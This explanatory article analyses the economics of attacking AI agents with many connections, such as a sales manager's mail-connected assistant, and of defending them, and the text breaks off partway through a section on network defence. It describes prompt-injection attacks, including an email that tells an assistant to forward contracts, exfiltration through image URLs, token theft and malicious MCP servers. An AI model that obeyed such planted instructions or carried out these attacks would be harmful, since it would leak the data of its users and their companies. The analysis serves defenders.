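# The economics of attacking AI agents as they gain connections

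## How agents are connected and how attackers get in

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. It can search a mailbox, look up a record or send a message, whereas a plain chatbot can only answer in text. A connection is any link that lets an agent read from or act on another system. Connections make an agent useful but also worth attacking, because whoever controls the agent gains some of what it can do. The economics of attacking agents deals with what that control is worth, what it costs to get, and how both change as people add connections. In 2025, thieves took access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy data from the accounts of many companies that had connected it.

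An AI office assistant for a sales manager might read her email and the company's shared documents, look up customer records and send messages in her name. Companies sell products like this to the general public. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes how its assistant Claude can search and read Gmail, open attachments, forward mail, and share or trash files in Google Drive. By default, Claude asks the user before it sends or shares anything. In "Auto mode", an automated check usually replaces that question, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

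The reach of such an assistant is everything an attacker could read or do after compromising it or its vendor. This can include accounts that nobody connected to the assistant. For example, many websites send password resets by email, so an attacker who controls the manager's mailbox may be able to reset the manager's passwords on those sites and log in.

### How the assistant gets its access

The assistant first has to prove to the mail service that it may open the manager's mailbox. It does this with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. The manager could give the assistant her password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the technical standard behind most such connections, describes the problems with this. An application given a password has to store it and can reach everything the password opens. The user cannot shut out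 one application without changing the password for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and all the data behind it.

An OAuth token avoids this. It is a credential that lets one application use a person's account in another without the password. The manager's assistant gets one as follows:

1. The company's administrator switches on the mail connection for the workspace.
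2. The manager clicks "connect", and the vendor's software sends her browser to the mail service's own login page.
3. She logs in there, and a consent screen lists what the assistant is asking for.
4. If she agrees, the mail service issues a code, which the vendor's servers exchange for an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. From then on the vendor's servers attach the access token to every request, and the mail service checks it before it answers.

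Access tokens expire. The refresh token serves to fetch new ones, so that the manager need not log in again each time.

A token's scope is the list of things it permits its holder to do. Google offers a Gmail scope that allows only sending mail, another that allows only reading it, a third that allows reading, composing and sending, and a widest one that also allows permanent deletion. Google puts read-only access in its most tightly controlled class and send-only access one class lower. That ranking makes sense for each scope alone, but the office assistant needs both. The pair is worth more to a thief than either scope alone, because the thief can read the mail to find secrets and then send them out.

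Security engineers recommend least privilege, giving a program only the access its present task needs. In practice, tokens often grant more. When a connection does not specify which scopes it requires, Anthropic has Claude request every scope that the service's authorization server publishes, and acknowledges that these may exceed the need. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback, arguing that a general-purpose program cannot know which scopes matter for a particular service and that the user can still narrow them at the consent screen. It also warns that an attacker who steals a broad token can use tools unrelated to the task for which the user granted it.

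An agent's reach also depends on which account its token belongs to. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, Claude normally inherits the permissions of the person using it, so the sales manager's assistant can't open a file that she can't open herself. But a custom connection that uses a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can open. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a similar case in ChatGPT, where an administrator can use privileged credentials to index a whole company's files. ChatGPT shows each employee only the files that employee may see, but the credentials give access to all the indexed files.

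Vendors store the tokens outside the AI model. OpenAI encrypts them, and ordinary software attaches them to requests without placing them in the text the model reads. A planted instruction is therefore unlikely to make the model reveal a token, but it may still make the model use the access the token gives. Anthropic likewise keeps the tokens for Claude's remote connections in what it calls a token vault, and deletes them when the user disconnects. A token store is a vendor's collection of credentials for many customers' accounts.

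Suppose the customer database has no ready-made connection. The company can add one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this standard. When the assistant's software connects, it requests a list of the server's tools. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, a list of the inputs it expects and usually a plain-language description, such as "find a customer by name or email address". The model reads these entries alongside the manager's request. If it judges the tool useful, it issues a call with the inputs filled in. The server then runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model reads before its next step. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but does not require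 this.

### Three ways in

The easiest way in for an outsider is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose an attacker emails a sales manager an apparent query about an order. Further down, the email contains an instruction to find the latest customer contract and forward it to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email and may follow the instruction. The attacker needs no password and no contact with the manager beyond that email. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that an attacker only needs to be able to add text to something the agent reads, such as a support ticket, a calendar event or a shared document.

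The weakness lies in how language models take in text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the user's request and the fetched email end up in one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison, a software developer, helped coin the term "prompt injection", modelling it on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying fault "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep commands separate from the material they are meant to work on.

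An attacker who steals credentials does not need to trick the model. With a mail token copied from a log file or a computer's memory, the attacker can query the mail service directly. The token usually works without the manager's password or second login step, because she completed the full login before the mail service issued it. The attacker can also take over her session with the assistant by phishing her password or copying the cookie her browser uses to show that she has logged in. A stolen session gives broader access than a token, which is limited to one service and one scope. The attacker can use every connected service through a single chat window and approve the assistant's permission requests.

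The remaining way in is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims by compromising a supplier or component they trust. Targets include the vendor's token store and the MCP server. Errico and colleagues found in 2025 that the MCP registry, a public directory of servers, required publishers only to prove that they owned a code repository or web domain, and did not review their code. A publisher can also attract users with a harmless server and make it malicious later. A malicious server can influence the model through both the tool's description and its results. If it runs on the user's computer, it has the same privileges as the program that started it. OpenAI does not vet the custom MCP servers that customers add to ChatGPT, and advises organizations to treat any data sent to one as shared with an outsider.

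Attackers can chain these methods. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an attacker who takes over an email account that an agent trusts and then uses it to send the agent instructions. The stolen credential makes the injection more convincing.

### The confused deputy and the conditions for data theft

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had let a compiler, a program that translates code, write to the directory where the compiler was stored so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler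 did, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy traced the fault to a program that "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and that could not specify which to use for each task. Hardy proposed using capabilities, objects that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The compiler would have written its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the user. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

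Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by a security company, applies the idea to AI agents, and it fits them closely. The office assistant has the sales manager's authority and reads text from anyone who writes to her. In one respect it is worse off than the compiler. The compiler received the file name in a marked slot, which identified it as the user's, whereas a stranger's instruction reaches the assistant in the middle of the data it has been told to read. Capabilities can limit what the assistant can touch during a task, but they don't show whose wish a sentence expresses.

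Ordinary software can be confused in the same way with no model involved. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers act as go-betweens and use one fixed identity with another service, such as a mail service, whichever program is asking. Once the manager has approved that identity, her browser keeps a record of the approval. MCP guidance describes how an attacker can register a program with the go-between and send her a link. If she clicks it, the mail service finds the earlier approval and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gets a token that gives access in her name. The attack fails if the go-between asks for consent separately for each program.

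Willison names three conditions for data theft by injection: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it has some way to send data out. A mailbox that can receive and send meets all three by itself. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. For example, if the agent can load an image from the web, an attacker can have it request an address containing the stolen text, then read the text in the web server's log.

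Removing any one of the three conditions blocks this kind of theft, and Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the route for sending data out generally the easiest to close. For example, an owner can let the assistant search mail but not send it, which closes the most obvious route and keeps the assistant useful. Even when all three conditions are met, the theft works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. In 2025 Willison thought an attacker could "easily" make it do so. The newest models resist far better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that such tests may miss, in which the planted text recommends an ordinary-looking software package that steals the data.

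### Two kinds of growth

An attacker can reach more data when one agent gains more connections. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who links an agent to a data warehouse, two task trackers, email and a customer support system. An instruction planted in any of them can draw data from all of them. An attacker could steal data through the sales manager's assistant from the day it got the mailbox. Adding the customer records lets a thief take more with the same email. A web browser adds little data to steal, but it opens a new place to plant instructions and a new way to get data out. Any entrance can be combined with any store of data and any exit, so an agent with two of each has eight paths from a planted instruction to a leak, and one with three of each has 27. The amount of data a thief can take does not multiply in this way, because each store adds its contents only once,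 however many paths lead to it.

Reach also grows when one vendor gains more customers. If 1,000 companies each connect one mailbox through the same vendor, no single agent has much reach, but a thief who gets usable tokens out of the vendor's token store can open mailboxes at all 1,000 companies with one theft. An attacker who hijacks agents by email would have to succeed separately at each company. If each company connects five systems instead of one, the store holds at least 5,000 tokens, because the number of customers is multiplied by the number of systems each one connects. A popular MCP server can concentrate risk in the same way.

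The sales manager's company can disconnect systems its assistant does not need. But it has no say in how many other customers its vendor signs up, so it can only choose the vendor carefully and limit what its own tokens can access.

### Money, secrets and damage

According to Dehghantanha, attackers' goals include data theft, fraud, unauthorized access and running up the victim's computing bills. A criminal and a foreign intelligence service may both copy the sales manager's mailbox for different reasons, and they will value it differently and spend different sums to get it.

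Saboteurs want the victim to suffer a loss, whether or not they gain anything themselves. They don't need a way to send data out, so their attacks don't require all three of Willison's conditions. They can attack an agent that reads outsiders' text and can delete files or cancel orders, even if it holds no secrets and can't send data out. Blocking outgoing data is a good defense against thieves, but it doesn't prevent sabotage.

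Spies want specific information about a specific target. A negotiating position may be worth a great deal to one government and nothing on a criminal market, so its resale price is a poor guide to how hard a spy will try to get it. Spies also benefit from staying unnoticed, so they may leave a stolen token unused for months or read only a little data at a time.

Attackers who want money have to turn access into it by selling data, extorting the owner or redirecting a payment. This step, monetization, often limits them more than the break-in does. For example, 1,000 mailboxes are worth little to a thief who can't find the few that contain something saleable. These attackers have reason to continue only while they expect an attempt to bring in more than it costs, so a defender can deter them by raising the cost or reducing the takings, even if some attacks would still succeed.

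## Economic models: when attacking an agent pays

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most people can't be facing an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Security textbooks often start with such an attacker, which means the defender has to block every possible attack. By Herley's count, there were two billion internet users at the time, so even two million criminals would each have 1,000 users to attend to. Most users also ignore most security advice and come to no harm, which would be hard to explain if every weakness drew a determined attacker.

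Herley's explanation is that criminals who want money have to make a profit. Over many attacks, they need

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the average cost. The gain is an average over failed attacks as well as successful ones. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. The condition stops mattering only if the prize is infinite or the attack is free, and Herley argues that neither ever happens. If spam really cost nothing to send, it would overwhelm all other traffic.

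*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get a thief into that person's bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth, so the attack is unprofitable at scale.

### Attacking everyone or choosing targets

Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. Doubling that number adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but doubles the cost of a per-target attack, such as a phone call to trick one particular employee.

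Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares mass attacks with per-target attacks using a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach 386 people for the same money. Personalizing an attack improves its odds. In one experiment, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%. But this 4.5-fold improvement doesn't make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people. Per-target attackers therefore have to pick victims worth far more than the average, which is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth.

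Prompt injection looks scalable because a single poisoned web page can compromise every user whose agent retrieves it (*The Promptware Kill Chain*, 2026). But *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can plant instructions on an obscure page, which few agents will read, whereas planting them on a popular page usually requires breaking into a well-defended server first.

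Email and calendar invitations avoid this problem because the attacker sends the instruction straight to the victim. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes such attacks on Google's Gemini assistant. It classes them as targeted but says scaling them up takes minimal extra effort. An attacker can choose the victims and still have costs close to a spammer's. Herley's two categories overlap here, and people who were once protected because they weren't worth an hour of an attacker's time lose some of that protection.

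### Finding the profitable targets

An attacker who spends effort on each target needs to know which ones are worth attacking. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and make money. Let d be the share of targets that are viable, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to cover the costs. An attacker who picks at random succeeds at the rate d. To reach T, the attacker needs some visible sign of a good target, such as a job title or a postcode. By Bayes' theorem, when d is small, the sign must be about T/d times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

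In Herley's example, 1 target in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, so the sign must be 500 times as common among viable targets. A population of one million would contain 100 viable targets. If half of these show the sign, but only 1 in 1,000 of the others do, the attacker goes after 50 viable targets and about 1,000 worthless ones, and succeeds about once in 21 attacks. The other 50 viable targets escape because they don't show the sign.

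Signs that accurately identify viable targets are rare. For comparison, Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites mammograms, which doctors have refined over decades with data from millions of cases. A positive result is still only about 14.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among women who don't. Criminals also have to find many victims before they can learn what victims have in common. Herley calculates that when viable targets become ten times rarer, the number an attacker finds can fall a thousandfold. He explains that scammers use an absurd story because they have to correspond at length with everyone who replies. The story puts off all but the most gullible, so the scammers waste less time on people who would never pay.

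An AI agent is a viable target only if it has access to something the attacker can sell and follows the planted instruction. If 1 company in 100 has an agent with such access, 1 agent in 100 would obey, and the two are unrelated, then 1 company in 10,000 is viable, as in Herley's example. Outsiders can rarely see what a private office assistant is connected to. Agents that software projects run in public are easier to study. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), 9 of 43 real injection attempts on the code-hosting site GitHub named the victim agent's own tools or output fields. A company that publishes which systems its agent can use makes this research easier for attackers.

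### Access is not yet money

Herley observes that getting into an account is often easier than getting money out of it. A thief with a bank password can order a transfer, but the bank will usually reverse it when it discovers the fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who receive the reversible transfer and send the money on by a route that can't be reversed. Each mule can receive one or two transfers before further transfers start to bounce. The supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal, so a thief who steals twice as many passwords doesn't earn twice as much.

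Extortion has become more profitable since Herley wrote. Herley mentioned ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, only as a possible strategy. By 2025, the average payout exceeded $2 million, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). But the experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated that only about 30% of victims pay, and they expected AI to raise that share very little. Whether a company pays depends on its finances, its backups and its insurer's advice, which a better-written ransom note doesn't change.

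An attacker can control most of an AI agent's spending and still make little profit from it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that trade shares, each with $20,000 to spend. One fake news item made an agent place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. The attacker doesn't receive that money, but makes about $10 per agent by trading just ahead of its orders. Posting the item costs almost nothing, and each further victim adds no cost. The attack is hardly worth the trouble against one agent, but it would bring in about $10,000 if 1,000 agents read the same news feed.

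### What language models change

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for the value of an attack to a criminal:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit

An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a weakness. Developing one costs the same whether it is used on one victim or a million, so criminals have favoured popular software and methods that work on everybody. Ransomware, which demands payment for all of a victim's files at once, is a typical example. A particular laptop may hold something its owner would pay more to protect than the files as a whole, but no criminal can afford to read through a million laptops to find it. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can do this reading, which allows an attack to reach many victims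 and be tailored to each one.

They tested this on the Enron emails, about half a million messages to and from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company. As a baseline, they used Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a standard tool companies use to find secrets in their own files.

| | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of processing all the emails | $1.50 | about $60 to $100 |
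| Passwords found | slightly over 300 | over 600 |
| Precision (share of finds that were really passwords) | just under 70% | over 95% |

The language model found twice as many passwords as the standard tool but cost at least 40 times as much. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40 to the thief. Their calculation assumes that removing false positives costs nothing, which favours the standard tool. They also warn against drawing much from the number of passwords found, because people emailed each other passwords far more often in 2002 than they do now.

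A standard tool can't search for blackmail material, since it has no fixed pattern. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. It correctly identified a man having an affair with a coworker. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running Claude on the whole email collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

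They also looked for weaknesses in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found three serious flaws for $270, or $90 each. They judged that attacking the extensions wouldn't pay because each had so few users. The result matters for agents because many MCP servers are also small programs with few users. Such programs used to be fairly safe because studying them wasn't worth a criminal's time, but that protection weakens as the cost of studying them falls.

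Carlini and colleagues concluded that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that this wouldn't last. They cited estimates that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold in three years. If prices had kept falling at that pace after the paper appeared in May 2025, the $60 to $100 Enron search would cost roughly $2 to $30 in December 2026. At $2, the language model would cost hardly more than the standard tool, and even a nearly worthless password would cover the difference.

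The cost of whole attacks supports the same conclusion. *Ransomware 3.0*, published three months after that paper, describes a prototype in which a language model carries out every stage of an attack. One run used 23,000 tokens, costing about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. At that cost, attackers could profit from victims too small to interest a criminal gang that has to pay salaries.

The newest models can also do things that Carlini and colleagues' models could not do at any price. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, collects figures that Anthropic published in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, in about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. It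 also turned a known Linux flaw into a working attack for less than $2,000.

Even with cheap models, tailoring an attack doesn't always pay. Herley calculated that personalizing spam pays only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email, which is less than the average price of one token in the *Ransomware 3.0* run. Language models help most where each victim is worth at least a few dollars, and an agent with access to a company's mail and customer records could easily be worth that much.

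### The break-even success rate

Suppose a criminal emails planted instructions to office assistants like the sales manager's. Each attempt costs $2, which covers adapting the message, sending it and sorting through whatever comes back. These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates. The break-even success rate is the success rate at which the criminal's expected gain equals the cost per attempt:

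break-even success rate = cost per attempt ÷ prize

If an attempt costs $2 and a hijacked assistant yields $20, the criminal breaks even when 10% of attempts succeed. If it yields $2,000, 0.1% is enough. Herley's 2012 paper gives the same rule in another form. Attacking everyone pays if the share of viable targets is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the net gain from a viable target and C is the cost of an attack. If 1% of targets are viable, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

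*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a game theory study, gives the rule from the defender's side. Attacks stop paying when the defender blocks more than a fraction 1 − (cost ÷ prize) of them. A filter that stops 99% of injections therefore protects the $20 assistant. The $2,000 assistant is still worth attacking, because an attempt that costs $2 brings in $20 on average.

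Success rates this low are hard to rule out by testing. Anthropic's test had no successes in 720 attempts, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which is four times what the criminal needs for a $2,000 prize.

The criminal also has costs before sending the first email, mainly for finding an instruction that works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that large upfront costs lead attackers to delay developing new exploits. For AI models, the cost depends on the target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates, for each model, how much an attacker on a budget would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety rules. The cost is lower when more of the candidate prompts work, because the attacker finds a reusable one sooner. Jailbreaks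 differ from injections, but attackers search for both by trying many candidates and keeping those that work.

The criminal has to spread this fixed cost over all attempts. The table shows the break-even success rate with no fixed cost and with a fixed cost of $5,000.

| Prize | No fixed cost | $5,000 spread over 1,000 attempts | $5,000 spread over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 35% | impossible |
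| $200 | 1% | 3.5% | 26% |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 2.6% |

With 100 attempts, the fixed cost comes to $50 per attempt, so a $20 prize wouldn't be worthwhile even if every attempt succeeded. A defender can therefore make attacks less profitable by blocking working instructions sooner. If a vendor blocks each new instruction after 100 attempts instead of 1,000, the success rate that the criminal needs for a $2,000 prize rises from 0.35% to 2.6%.

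lucavauda draws a different lesson from falling costs. When an attempt costs $20 or less, what matters is how many attempts an attacker can afford, since even a tiny chance of success becomes near-certainty after enough of them. This is right about the danger to defenders as a group. With a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But the attacker pays for every attempt, so making more of them doesn't turn a losing attack into a profitable one unless it spreads a fixed cost or teaches the attacker something. lucavauda argues that it does teach, because attackers use what they learn from one attempt in the next. Defenders can learn from failed attempts too, if they notice them.

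### When value grows faster than connections

Connecting an agent to more systems gives a criminal more data to steal and more ways to reach it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's attack surface, meaning all the places where someone could attack it, as growing "with the product of the additions rather than their sum". An agent with two inputs that an attacker can write to, two private sources and two outlets has 8 paths to a leak. An agent with four of each has 64, although its private data has only doubled.

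Suppose each private source is worth $500 to the attacker and each path works 1% of the time.

- With two of each, 4 paths lead to each source. The attacker has a 3.9% chance of reaching it, and can expect to take $39 in all from the two sources.
- With four of each, 16 paths lead to each source. The chance rises to 14.9%, and the expected takings from the four sources are $297.

Doubling the connections multiplies the attacker's expected takings by about 7.5. The cost needn't rise nearly as much, since one message per input can name every source and every outlet. If each path worked half the time, though, the expected takings would only slightly more than double, from $938 for the smaller agent to almost the full $2,000 for the larger one, because the attacker could already reach nearly everything in the smaller agent.

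This calculation treats the paths as independent, and they probably aren't. The same model reads the email and the support ticket, so if it ignores an instruction in one, it will often ignore it in the other. If all the paths worked or failed together, the attacker's chance would stay at 1% however many paths there were, and the expected takings would rise from $10 to $20. A real agent probably falls between these two cases, so doubling its connections would increase the expected takings at least in proportion to the data, and possibly by several times more.

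Some data is also worth more when combined. A list of customers and their unpaid invoices might sell for $200, and access to one sales manager's outgoing mail for $100. A criminal with both can write to the customers from the manager's own address and ask them to pay into a new account, which might bring in $3,000. Similarly, a password found in a shared document can open a system that nobody connected to the agent. The most worrying connections are those that let an attacker turn information into a payment or further access.

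The value of attacking an agent also levels off for other reasons. Connected systems often hold copies of the same documents, and finding a contract in both the mailbox and the shared drive doesn't let a thief sell it twice. People also tend to connect their most important systems first, so the tenth connection usually adds less value than the second. An extortionist who holds twice as many files can't necessarily demand twice the ransom, because the company's ability to pay hasn't changed.

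Competition between criminals further reduces what they earn. Herley argues that an attack anyone can automate floods the market with stolen goods and drives their price down. According to *Small World*, a study of attackers who compete for the same victims, several attackers together always extract less than one would alone. A widely known method of hijacking agents may therefore earn each criminal little, while the victims still bear the damage.

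### Vendors with many customers

A vendor's token store becomes a better target as the vendor gains customers, even if each customer's data is worth no more than before. Suppose an attempt to break into the store costs $20,000, and the average customer's data is worth $200 to the thief. If the vendor has 1,000 customers, their data is worth $200,000 in total, so the attack pays on average if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. If the vendor grows to 10,000 customers without improving its security, the total rises to $2 million and the break-even success rate falls to 1%.

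The thief still has to sort through what the tokens open. If a person has to spend $150 worth of time on each customer's data, only $50 of the $200 is left. The prize from 1,000 customers shrinks to $50,000, and the break-even success rate rises to 40%. If a language model can do the sorting for $2 per customer, the break-even rate falls back to about 10%. The cheap reading that Carlini and colleagues describe may therefore matter most in thefts from vendors, where the thief gets a huge amount of material at once and most of it is worthless.

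A vendor that notices the theft can cancel all its tokens at once, so the thief gains only from the accounts emptied before then. Stealing more tokens than the thief can use in that time adds nothing to the takings. Fast detection therefore limits losses more at a large vendor than at a small one, whose few accounts may be emptied within minutes.

### Searching at the victim's expense

A hijacked agent can search the data for the attacker while the victim pays for the computing, whereas a thief with a stolen token has to run and pay for the search. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) describes this in AI coding editors, programs in which an agent writes and runs code. The planted instruction told the agent to look anywhere on the computer for credentials to Amazon's cloud service. One agent started with a broad search, narrowed it to the users' home directories, and then looked in the folder where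 those credentials are normally kept, so the attacker didn't need to know how the files were arranged.

This removes much of the attacker's cost of searching within one victim's systems. An instruction such as "find the latest customer contract" works in any company, whatever the contract's name or location. Smaller victims also become worth attacking, because the criminal no longer spends time on each one. In the earlier example, an attempt that cost $2 mostly because of sorting might cost $0.20, and the break-even success rate for a $200 prize would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

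The savings have limits. The attacker usually writes the instruction before seeing any of the data, so the agent has to guess what would be valuable. A long search also gives both the model and the owner more chances to detect the attack. The agent also can't tell the criminal which companies to attack or persuade a victim to pay a ransom.

### Attackers who need no profit

Herley's condition applies only to attackers who want money, and Carlini and colleagues exclude governments from their model because governments already have all the resources they could need. Spies don't have to sell what they get from an AI agent, so the difficulty of turning access into money doesn't protect against them. They also don't have to find viable targets in a large population, because they have usually chosen the target before the method.

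Cost still matters to spies when they compare methods. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 0.1% of the time, each success costs $2,000 on average. If the alternative is a $50,000 operation to break into the network, injection is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than 0.004% of the time, and no defender can realistically prove that the success rate is lower than that.

In practice, a spy can't send 25,000 emails to one sales manager without someone noticing. Suppose the spy can make 50 attempts before being discovered. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the spy has a 92% chance of getting in. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 5%. Making the model harder to fool and spotting failed attempts early both reduce the spy's chance of success, while adding a few dollars to the cost of each attempt has almost no effect.

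As another defence against criminals, Herley suggests fake accounts that look profitable and waste their effort. A spy can easily tolerate the waste, but a fake document that no employee has any reason to open can still trigger an alert when the agent reads it.

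## Economic models: how to divide a defence budget

A company that knows what attackers could gain from its agent still has to decide how much to spend on protection and what to buy. Economists first studied how much to spend, and most later models change their answer by assuming that the attacker responds or that one breach can lead to another.

### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a single firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. No attacker makes any choices in their model. There is only a fixed chance that someone attacks, and the firm chooses how much money, z, to add to its security. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, v the probability that an attack succeeds with the security already in place, and S(z, v) the probability that it succeeds after the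 firm has spent z. The net benefit of spending z is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar buys less protection than the one before. For two families of the function S, they prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more on security.

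The best amount is often lower. Suppose L is $400,000 for the sales manager's assistant, every attack would succeed without further protection, and spending $100,000 would halve that risk. In one of the two families, S is v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The company should then spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. Spending another $100,000 would cut the risk only from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by about $67,000.

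In the other family, S is v^(αz + 1), and highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. With the same L and α, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units, when so many people know about the plan that guarding the secret achieves little. Similarly, if dozens of badly protected programs can already read a shared drive, securing the agent's access to it hardly changes the chance of a leak.

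Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every function that meets their conditions, and Willemson later showed that it doesn't. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs functions that meet the conditions but for which the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson dropped the requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous, the figure rose to almost 100%. Hausken had already found functions that exceeded the ceiling, but they were further from the original model. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to a wide range of functions, so it remains a fair guide where returns diminish smoothly.

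Willemson's examples start from threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum, and owners of agents can often do the same. Suppose the assistant's ability to send mail creates an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and switching it off would cost $90,000 in staff time. Switching it off is worthwhile, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Restricting it only partly might achieve very little.

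Assuming a fixed chance of attack is a bigger problem, because criminals choose profitable targets. A new connection can therefore raise both the loss from a breach and the chance that someone attempts one. Gordon and Loeb also leave out cases like an agent's credentials, where one purchase protects several sets of information with related risks.

### When other firms' security matters

A company's risk also depends on the businesses whose messages its agent reads. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study firms deciding whether to buy protection when each firm's risk depends partly on the others' decisions. If the firms are identical, then over a wide range of costs and risks it is stable for all of them to buy protection and also stable for none of them to.

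Suppose two companies' agents read each other's mail, and a breach would cost either company $1 million. Each has a 10% chance of a direct breach, which protection would prevent. If its partner is unprotected, a company also has a 20% chance of a breach through the partner, which its own protection wouldn't stop. Protection is therefore worth $100,000 to a company whose partner is protected, but only $80,000 if the partner is unprotected, because 20% of the time the company would suffer the loss anyway. If protection costs $90,000, each company should buy it only if the other does. With ten unprotected partners, protection would be worth only about $11,000.

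The arithmetic assumes that a company can suffer the loss only once. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) makes this assumption explicit, extends the model to firms that differ, and gives conditions for tipping, in which a change by some firms leads others to follow. The assumption fits the theft of a trade secret, since a second leak adds little harm, but not payment fraud, because a criminal can redirect one invoice this month and another the next. When a company's partners are careless, protection against fraud therefore keeps more of its value than protection against leaks does.

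The advice also changes if the protection stops attacks that come through partners. A filter on all incoming mail would be worth $100,000 to a company with one protected partner, but $280,000 if that partner were unprotected. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar argue in *Network Security and Contagion* that the usual argument that firms will spend too little is incomplete for a related reason. Security investments are strategic substitutes, meaning that a firm gains less from investing when others invest more.

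### Protecting the centre

Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, consider a Designer who controls the whole network. The Designer chooses how to link its nodes and how much defence to give each one. An Adversary then chooses which nodes to attack and, after winning one, decides where to go next along the links. The two sides fight over each node in a Tullock contest, in which the outcome depends on how much each has committed. In its simplest form,

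chance of a successful attack = attack resources ÷ (attack resources + defence resources)

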